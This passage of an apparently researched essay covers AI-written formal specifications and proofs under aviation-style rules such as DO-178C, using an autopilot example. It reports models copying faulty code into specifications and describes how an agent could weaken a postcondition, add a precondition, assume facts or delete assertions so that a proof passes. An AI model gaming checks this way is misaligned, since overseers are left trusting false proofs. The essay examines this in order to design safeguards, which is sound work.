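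For the autopilot requirement "below 120 knots or above 25 degrees", a measure of this kind requires a test case in which pitch alone causes the disconnection, such as 200 knots and 30 degrees, but MC/DC of the faulty code does not require one.

Whalen and colleagues used a model checker to generate tests for each measure, then ran them on a model of the system.

| | One test per requirement | "If" part comes true | Unique first cause |
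|---|---|---|---|
| Cases to cover | 293 | 293 | 887 |
| Tests generated | 293 | 293 | 715 |
| Generation time | 3 minutes | 14 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Decision coverage of the model | 46.4% | 85.8% | 83.0% |
| MC/DC of the model | 0.3% | 23.9% | 53.5% |

Of the 887 cases, 715 produced a test. No test could exist for the other 172, because the condition in question made no difference to whether the requirement held. Many had a harmless explanation, such as a design stricter than the requirement. Others exposed weaknesses in the requirements that the researchers had not known about, even though the model had already passed verification against all 293 of them.

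Even the strictest tests covered only about half of the MC/DC obligations in the model. Whalen and colleagues traced part of the shortfall to how people had written the formal requirements. Under one requirement, the system must be active when it is in independent mode. "Independent mode" names a formula in the model that combines six conditions, but it appears in the requirement as a single condition, so the tests do not have to exercise the formula. Adding a requirement that defined the mode produced 13 more tests.

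Whalen and colleagues warn that stating requirements in a model's own internal terms is a form of circular reasoning. It is also a way to copy from the code without noticing. Suppose the autopilot code defines `out_of_limits` as `airspeed < 120`, and the formal specification says that `disconnect` is true exactly when `out_of_limits` is true. This sounds like a requirement, and the proof succeeds, but the pitch condition is missing because the specification took its definition of `out_of_limits` from the program. The researchers recommend stating requirements only in terms of the system's inputs, or adding requirements that define each internal name.

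Code coverage is then useful as a second measurement, as in DO-178C's two-step analysis. Besides the usual explanations, a gap in code coverage may mean that the measure applied to the requirements was too lax. But none of this helps if the engineers who wrote the original requirements also forgot pitch.

### Examples worked out from the requirement

The most direct check for a copied specification is to give it pairs of inputs and outputs and see which it accepts. An engineer decides from the requirement which pairs it should accept. The table shows this check for the three autopilot specifications.

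| Airspeed | Pitch | Output | By the requirement | Weak | Copied | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30 | Disconnect | Right | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| 200 | 30 | Stay connected | Wrong | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| 200 | 0 | Disconnect | Wrong | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| 100 | 0 | Stay connected | Wrong | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

The copied specification fails the first row because it rejects a right answer. The weak specification passes that row but fails the next two because it accepts wrong answers. A set of examples therefore needs wrong outputs as well as right ones. It also needs pitch angles above 25 degrees, since the copied specification handles every case correctly at or below that angle. Requirement coverage is one way to make sure they are included.

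According to Amaral and colleagues, a method by Lahiri (2024) changes the expected results of existing tests to produce wrong outputs, then checks whether the specification rejects them. It does not need a program. Endres and colleagues use a method closer to ordinary mutation, in which a language model writes faulty versions of the program. Their method had already found two of the five weaknesses that MutDafny later exposed.

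Testing a specification against altered outputs can miss a weak specification or flag a good one. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a program that picks the odd numbers out of a list. A specification that didn't require the numbers to stay in their original order passed an earlier mutation-based method, but ordinary tests from the task exposed it. The paper also points out that when several outputs are correct, a change may turn one correct output into another, and the tool then reports a good specification as faulty for accepting it.

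Examples catch mistakes that a language model misses when it reads a specification. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment on contest problems, a model that judged the specifications by reading them overlooked 26% of the failures that examples had exposed. The measured success rate also fell steadily as the researchers added tests, so passing a handful of examples is weak evidence that a specification is correct.

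The examples must stay fixed while the specification changes, or a model may adjust them to fit the specification. In the AUXSPEC project, Wang and colleagues fixed their test cases before writing any specification. They took the expected outputs from a reference solution, which is also code but is separate from the code being specified. They still found mistakes in 31 of 3,037 problems that had passed both the tests and the model judges when they tried to prove that the two forms of each postcondition agreed.

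Where there is documentation but no tests, a second specification can serve as a similar check. *LM2Alloy* (2026) describes giving a language model the documentation in one session and the source code in another. It treats differences between the resulting specifications as a sign that the code has drifted from its intended behavior. For the autopilot, only one specification would mention pitch. The comparison loses its value if the documentation was written from the code.

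### How often models copy the fault

Wang, Chen and colleagues also tested their three models on 903 faulty C programs that people had submitted to programming contests. The models received the requirement and the code, but no warning that the code was wrong. A specification faithful to the requirement should make the proof fail. Of the 1,730 specifications that were valid in form, 185 still let the proof succeed. The researchers classified these automatically, attributing 111 to copying from the code and 74 to weakness.

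That division is less certain than the total. The classification came from running the faulty program on test cases with its contract enabled and counting how often the contract stopped the program. A program never violates a postcondition that describes it exactly, so a postcondition copied exactly from the faulty code would accept every wrong answer in the tests. Under the published rule, it would apparently count as weak.

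The researchers' manual reading of 150 specifications is better evidence. Of the 75 that had passed on faulty code, they attributed 48 to copying the code and 27 to being too weak. Copying was the more common reason for a false proof by either count, even though every prompt included the requirement.

GPT-5.5, the strongest of the three models, produced the fewest false proofs, with 33 from 727 valid specifications, compared with 83 from 490 for GPT-5.4-mini. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite pattern for misguided tests, where better models did worse. But 27 of GPT-5.5's 33 false proofs (82%) were in the copied category, compared with 48 of GPT-5.4-mini's 83 (58%). If the manual reading is a fair guide to these labels, mutation and uniqueness checks will miss a growing share of the remaining false proofs as models improve.

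## What would the rule be when one AI writes the specification, the code and the proof?

Checks on a finished specification can show that it is weak, but most cannot show that it was copied from the code. Aviation had the same problem with tests and responded by controlling where tests come from. An equivalent rule for proofs would control where the formal specification comes from.

Parts of such a rule already exist in research. Qian and colleagues fix the specification before the model writes any code, then let the model change only the code and the proof annotations. Farchi's *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026) also recommends settling the formal contract first. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) explains why invented proof steps do no harm, which is a reason to leave annotations out of the rule. The other parts are extrapolations from DO-178C.

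| Part of the rule | Counterpart in DO-178C | Basis for applying it to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Every clause of the top-level specification traces to a requirement | Every test case traces to a requirement | Extrapolation |
| The author of the specification does not see the code | Tests do not come from the code | Extrapolation; Qian and colleagues work this way |
| Proof annotations may follow the code | None | Qian and colleagues; reason from Kleppmann |
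| The author fixes the specification before the code exists | The tester fixes the expected result before running the code | Qian and colleagues; Farchi |
| After a failed proof, any change to the specification needs a reason from the requirement | A test that closes a coverage gap comes from a requirement | Extrapolation |
| Every gap receives an explanation | Engineers explain all code that the tests did not exercise | Extrapolation |

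The top-level specification consists of the preconditions and postconditions for the whole component, along with every definition they use. The requirement has to come from outside the AI, because if the AI also wrote it and nobody else approved it, a description of the code could pass as a requirement, as it can in aviation.

Tracing between the requirements and the specification has to work in both directions. It has to reveal any part of a requirement that the specification omits, and any clause added without a requirement, which someone must then justify.

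### Specification first: an online bank

In early 2026, Farchi used ChatGPT to try a specification-first process on money transfers in an online bank. An AI reviews the written requirement for ambiguities, and a person settles them. The AI then proves the most important property, and the program checks that property as it runs. The AI then writes a contract in Z, an older specification notation, and generates the code, which nobody reads.

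The property is that a transfer never changes the total money in the bank. When asked for a proof, the AI raised questions that the requirement had left open, such as whether a balance may become negative. The first program had 106 lines. Adding scheduled transfers increased the program to 265 lines, but the property and its proof stayed the same because a scheduled transfer is an ordinary transfer that happens later.

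The Z contract named the user sending the money and the account it came from, but did not require the account to belong to that user, so a program could meet the contract while taking money from a stranger. The proof did not reveal this omission because the total is the same whichever account the money comes from. Farchi found it by reviewing the contract against the requirement, which does mention ownership. Tracing each part of the requirement to a clause in the contract would also expose it.

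This is a small case study with no comparison group, so it shows that the process can work but not that it reduces errors. Farchi generated the code before the Z contract and, in hindsight, recommends the opposite order. The proofs cover only the specification, and nobody proved that the Python code satisfies it. Once specifications grew beyond a few pages, the AI sometimes dropped whole sections without warning.

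### Why proof annotations are exempt

Proof annotations depend on the code. The program that computed twice y by repeated addition needed the loop invariant x = 2 × i, where i counts the passes through the loop. If the programmer had written `x := 2 * y`, there would be no loop and no need for an invariant. Someone who had not seen the code could not know whether to write an invariant, or which one.

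The exemption is safe because the proof checker checks the annotations. Kleppmann writes that a language model may "hallucinate nonsense" in a proof, but the checker will reject it and make the model try again.

The same reasoning applies to contracts for helper functions inside the program, as long as the prover verifies each helper against its contract. If a helper's postcondition is too weak, the proof of the function that calls it fails, and if it is too strong, the proof of the helper itself fails. Either mistake takes time to fix but does not produce a false result.

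Assumptions need different treatment, because a checker accepts them without proof. Ma and colleagues used some because proving every existing function that the new code called would have taken too much work. They described each of these functions with an axiom, which the prover takes as true. Other agents then ran the real functions on many inputs, and a single contradictory result was enough to reject an axiom. They also rejected any proof that used `sorry`, a Lean command that makes the checker accept an unproved step.

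An axiom about existing code has to match what the code does, so whoever writes the axiom needs to see the code. But the project should list and justify each axiom, as DO-333 requires for the assumptions behind a proof.

The exemption also depends on a machine checking the proof. Farchi checked the bank proof by reading it. The proof subtracts the amount from one account and adds it to another, which assumes that the two accounts are different, but this assumption is not in the requirement. If a customer transfers money from an account to itself, a program that reads both balances before changing either will alter the total. A proof checker would have rejected the proof until someone stated the assumption.

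### One failed proof

A session is one run of a model, with access only to the text and files its operator provides. Suppose one session writes a faithful specification of the autopilot requirement, in which `disconnect` is true exactly when `airspeed < 120` or `pitch > 25`. A second session writes the code but omits the pitch condition. The proof fails, and the prover gives a counterexample in which the program keeps the autopilot connected at 200 knots and 30 degrees of pitch.

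An agent that may edit everything has several ways to make the next proof succeed.

| Edit | What the new proof establishes | What stops it under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Add pitch to the code | The program meets the requirement | Nothing, since this is the right correction |
| Remove pitch from the postcondition | The program does what it does | The requirement mentions pitch |
| Add the precondition `pitch <= 25` | The program is right when the nose is not too high | The requirement sets no such limit |
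| Assume without proof that pitch never exceeds 25 | The same | Nobody can justify the assumption |

All four edits produce a valid proof, so an agent that aims only to complete the proof has no reason to prefer the correct one. Qian and colleagues warn about the third edit because a specification that excludes valid inputs makes the proof artificially easy. Wang and Sun's system must revise the contract before it revises the code.

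Under the rule, the second session may freely edit the code and the annotations, but not the specification. Those edits should usually be enough, since the counterexample points to pitch and the agent can add the missing condition.

If the agent concludes that the specification is wrong, it can ask for a change. The request should include the inputs but not the program's output. For example, it could ask what should happen at 200 knots and 30 degrees. A reviewer who has the requirement but hasn't seen the code answers "disconnect", and the specification stays as it is. Engineers should treat a coverage gap in testing the same way.

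Sometimes the specification is wrong. Suppose its author typed `pitch >= 25` and the code correctly used `pitch > 25`. The proof would fail at exactly 25 degrees. The reviewer would read "above 25" in the requirement, correct the specification, record the reason and have the prover repeat every proof that used the old clause.

The requirement may also not answer the question. If the pitch sensor has stopped working, neither the reviewer nor the agent can tell from the requirement what the autopilot should do. An engineer then has to write a derived requirement, justify it and pass it to the safety assessors before the specification changes.

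A tool can pick out the changes that need the closest attention. Let P and Q be the old precondition and postcondition, and P′ and Q′ the revised ones. The revised specification demands at least as much as the old one if, for every input x and output y,

P(x) implies P′(x), and

P(x) and Q′(x, y) together imply Q(x, y).

If both tests pass, any program that meets the revised specification also meets the old one. Adding the precondition fails the first test, because a pitch of 30 degrees satisfies P but not P′. Removing pitch from the postcondition fails the second, because at 200 knots and 30 degrees the revised version requires the autopilot to stay connected and the old version forbids it.

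Qian and colleagues use the same two directions to compare a model's specification with a list of obligations, so that a needlessly restrictive precondition earns no credit. Applying them to revisions is an extrapolation. The tests cannot replace the reviewer, because even the legitimate correction from `>=` to `>` fails the second test. A revision that passes both still needs a reason, since a stricter specification may reject correct programs.

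### Gaps that remain after a successful proof

Even after the proof succeeds, the checks for weak specifications may find a gap, such as a line that no proof used or a change to the code after which it still meets the specification. Most of DO-178C's explanations for untested code can be adapted to these gaps.

| Explanation in DO-178C | Equivalent for a proof | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
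| Missing test | Missing clause | Write the clause from the existing requirement |
| Inadequate requirement | The same | Correct the requirement, then write the clause |
| Extraneous code | The same | Remove the code and repeat the affected proofs |
| Deactivated code | The same | Show that it cannot run by accident, or prove it for the configuration that uses it |

The two added lines changed the stall warning when a maintenance flag was on. If the mechanics need them, the requirement is inadequate, but if a programmer left them in after a trial, they are extraneous. The developer has to find out which is true, and cannot resolve the mismatch between the code and the requirement by asking a model to describe the lines in a new clause.

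Proof also produces two kinds of harmless gap that need explaining. First, a requirement may permit several answers, as when two fuel tanks tie for the least fuel. The developer should then note that the requirement leaves the choice open on purpose. Second, some code affects only speed. For example, a program may store earlier results to avoid recalculating them. Changing how many results it stores doesn't change the output, so no postcondition about the output will detect the change. This code should trace to a requirement on running time.

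### Separating the work

If one AI session writes the specification, the code and the proof, it can copy the code into the specification, and it can also misread the requirement the same way in both. Removing its access to the code prevents the copying but not the misreading.

| Author of the specification | Can the author copy the code? | Shared misreadings of the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The session that wrote the code | Yes | Very likely |
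| A fresh session of the same model | No, if it cannot open the code | Still likely |
| A different model | No, on the same condition | Probably fewer |
| A person | No, on the same condition | Probably fewest, if the person knows the aircraft |

The last column contains judgements, not measurements. The case for a fresh session is based partly on the experiments in which models wrote better tests when given a description instead of the faulty code.

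Starting a fresh session is easy, but it hides the code only if access is strictly limited. An agent with access to the project's files can open the program, and comments, change logs and earlier test results can also reveal what the program does. Even the function's signature (its name and its lists of inputs and outputs) can mislead. Qian and colleagues gave their models the signature along with the requirement, which is reasonable because a formal specification needs names for the inputs. But if a programmer who forgot about pitch had written the autopilot's signature, it would list only airspeed, and the author of the specification would have no variable for pitch. The signature should therefore come from the design, not the finished code.

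A fresh session of the same model does little to prevent repeated misreadings. If one session takes "the tank with the least fuel" to mean the lowest percentage, another may well do so too. A different model is more likely to read the phrase differently, though models train on much of the same text. Human programmers have the same problem. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson found that 27 programs written independently from one specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict.

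Two models can be more useful than one if each writes a specification from the requirement and a prover searches for an input on which the specifications disagree. For the fuel tanks, it might find a large tank with 300 litres, which is 10% of its capacity, and a small tank with 200 litres, which is 50%. A person then has to say which tank the software should report. If both models misread the requirement in the same way, the prover finds no disagreement for a person to resolve.

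Unlike a model that has only the written requirement, a person can ask the people who wrote it. But many engineers find formal logic hard to write, and people made many mistakes in the CLEVER reference specifications. Farchi proposes a compromise in which the person reads and writes ordinary language with some simple mathematics, while the AI handles the Z notation. A person can also approve worked examples. An engineer who has never read a postcondition can still confirm that the autopilot should disconnect at 200 knots and 30 degrees.

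Reviewers need the same separation as authors. In *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), agents copied functions from the standard Python interpreter into Lean, and each copy counted only after a different agent accepted it. That reviewer needs the code because the aim is an exact copy, but a reviewer of a requirements-based specification should have the requirement instead of the code.

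Ma and colleagues had their reviewing agents attack the specification. Some tried to write a wrong program that it would accept, and others looked for correct behaviour that it would reject. The agents labelled each trial program as right or wrong, and the prover then showed whether the specification classified it the same way. This is better than asking a model for its opinion, because a successful attack produces a program that anyone can inspect. But the labels still depend on the agents reading the requirement correctly, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that no method can guarantee that a formal specification matches an intention expressed in ordinary language.

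### Learning from the code

Programmers often find out what a program should do by building it, which is a common objection to fixing a specification first. DO-178C allows for this through derived requirements. Suppose the agent writing the autopilot discovers that the pitch sensor sends no data for two seconds after it is switched on. It can report this, and an engineer can decide that the autopilot must stay disconnected until data arrives. Writing the code revealed that a requirement was missing, but what the program happens to do during those two seconds does not determine what the requirement should be.

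Developers can also build a prototype first, write down what they learn as requirements, and then discard the prototype. Rewriting the program used to take a lot of work, so a team under pressure would be tempted to keep the prototype and describe its behaviour as the requirement. Rewriting takes much less work when an AI can do it. Farchi treats code as something to regenerate whenever the specification changes.

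The objection is stronger for existing software without good requirements, such as Python. According to Andrews and Zhang, Python has a reference manual but no precise written definition, so in practice the standard interpreter's behaviour defines the language. Their agents copied the interpreter's functions line by line and tested each copy against the real interpreter on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed review. The work also led to 418 bug reports, including about 55 bugs that can crash the interpreter or corrupt memory.

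A model copied from the code can be very useful for finding bugs, because writing a proof forces its author to state what happens in odd cases, and some of the answers are plainly wrong. But agreement between the code and the model is not evidence that the code is correct, just as tests derived from the code earn no credit under DO-178C.

### Does a proof make the rule unnecessary?

A proof needs more supervision than a set of tests in one respect, because it covers every input that its assumptions allow. If a model copies a postcondition from faulty code, the proof can hide the fault at every input where it occurs, while a tester who copies an expected result from the code hides it at only one input.

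Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a case in which Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, had an AI model formalise an existing software library in Lean. This produced 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus welcome the result but argue that such a run does not show that the code is correct, because a checked proof covers only the formal model and specification it uses. As proofs become easier to produce, they write, the hard part becomes choosing the specification and the assumptions. Their employer sells verification services, but the experiments on model-written specifications support their argument.

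A proof can also leave out parts of the system. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes testing a program that had Lean proofs. In 105 million runs, the tests found no memory errors in the application itself, but they found two bugs outside what the proofs covered.

### The cost of the rule

The exemption covers most of the work in an AI-written proof. In a project that Anthropic published in October 2026, Claude produced about 180 million lines of proof, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. A typical program had about 18,000 machine instructions and 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 lines per instruction. That is too much text for anyone to review, but no one needs to because a checker verifies it.

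The rule adds a second session for the specification, a table of links to the requirements and a review of each change. The amount of extra work depends mainly on the length of the specification, which is usually far shorter than the proof. Fewer proofs may succeed once the specification is set, because an agent can no longer weaken a clause that is hard to prove, but this is a drawback only if the lost proofs were worth having.

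The human work is harder to reduce. Someone has to write or approve the requirements and answer the questions that come up when a proof fails. *who watches the watchers* describes ten agents that built and proved a version of the compression library zlib on their own, which was possible partly because zlib is an established program with a published format. For a new autopilot, engineers have to supply those answers.

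The rule could be stricter for programs whose failure would do more harm, as it is with DO-178C's software levels. Every program would need the separate session, since it adds little work, but only those whose failure could injure someone would also need a human author or reviewer.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Some properties seem to need no requirement from the project, because hardly anyone wants a program that crashes or writes outside its memory. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports the largest test of this idea. In a collaboration with the company Theorem, Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

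The properties came from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to find failures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that Anthropic restated the expected outcomes of these tests as properties of the compiled programs. For any input under 64 megabytes, the program must exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. According to OpenNET, the conversion from test to specification was automatic. Claude then wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq checked them.

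The standard of correctness therefore existed before the proofs and came from outside the session that produced them, so Claude did not decide what the libraries should do. In the rule's terms, each specification traces to a general requirement that applies to almost any program. OpenNET reports that during this work Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

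However, the exception for general properties is narrow. The autopilot program that ignores pitch never crashes, so it would pass the same kind of proof. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such faults logic bugs, in which the program breaks the unwritten rules about how it should work. Automated tools seldom detect them because they rarely cause a visible failure such as a crash.

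Assertions are a borderline case. A programmer writes them inside the code to state what should be true at that point, so they are specific to the project and may repeat the programmer's mistakes. An agent allowed to repair the library could also delete an assertion it cannot prove. Changes to assertions should therefore need a reason from outside the code, like changes to any other part of the specification.

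According to EconoTimes, the guarantee also applies only to the 239 entry points where the fuzz tests call the libraries, and to a model of a single-threaded program running on Linux with a fixed amount of memory. A developer who relied on the proof would have to check that these assumptions hold.

OpenNET also reports two proofs that cover more than crashes. Claude proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel follows RFC 1950, the published description of the zlib format. That document is independent of the kernel's code, so it can serve as the requirement. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it follows the behaviour of the standard interpreter. No equally precise document exists for Python, so the project compared the two interpreters on more than 1.7 million random programs. They agreed on 99.95%, so they differed on roughly 850, all in known edge cases.

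### AI-written code and tests under DO-178C

Aviation regulators are still developing their guidance on AI. EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue of its AI concept paper and accepted comments until 12 August. The FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. Much of the discussion concerns systems that learn from data and then perform a task themselves. In a 2026 paper on its approach, EASA points out that the behaviour of such systems may be hard to describe fully by passing requirements down from one level to the next. EUROCAE and SAE International, another standards body, concluded in a joint report that traditional assurance methods are not enough for these systems.

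The problem is different when a language model writes source code, because the finished code is ordinary software that engineers can trace to requirements and test like any other. DO-178C can be applied to it without changes. According to Pothon, the committee had instructions to keep the objectives independent of any technology. For example, the objective that source code complies with its low-level requirements is the same whether a person or a model wrote the code.

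The rule on tests does not depend on who writes them either, so a model's tests count only if they come from the requirements. The developer must still show that the test procedures are correct, which Pothon lists as the first objective in Table A-7. If a test's expected result was copied, the developer must compare that expected result with the requirement.

A developer who wants to skip some of this checking needs tool qualification, the process of showing that a tool is reliable enough for its job. DO-178C requires it when a tool replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies the output. A team would therefore have to qualify a model if it stopped reviewing the model's code because the model seldom makes mistakes, but not if it reviewed and tested all the code as usual. Qualifying a model would be difficult because its answers vary and its supplier often replaces it. A proof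 checker, which Kleppmann describes as a small program that is itself verified, is a better candidate.

It is less clear how the independence requirement would apply. Under DO-178C, verification is independent when a person other than the developer does it, and a tool may do equivalent work. A second session of the same model is not a person, and using it as a tool would raise the same qualification problem. For objectives that require independence, a company would probably have to use a human reviewer or persuade the authority to accept another arrangement.

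A company could also propose a different process, since DO-178C is not the only acceptable method. In 2019, EASA and the FAA set up a joint task force with industry to decide how to assess alternatives, and it produced twenty criteria that another standard should meet. A developer seeking approval for software that an AI had specified, written and proved could start from these criteria, but would still have to explain where the specification came from.
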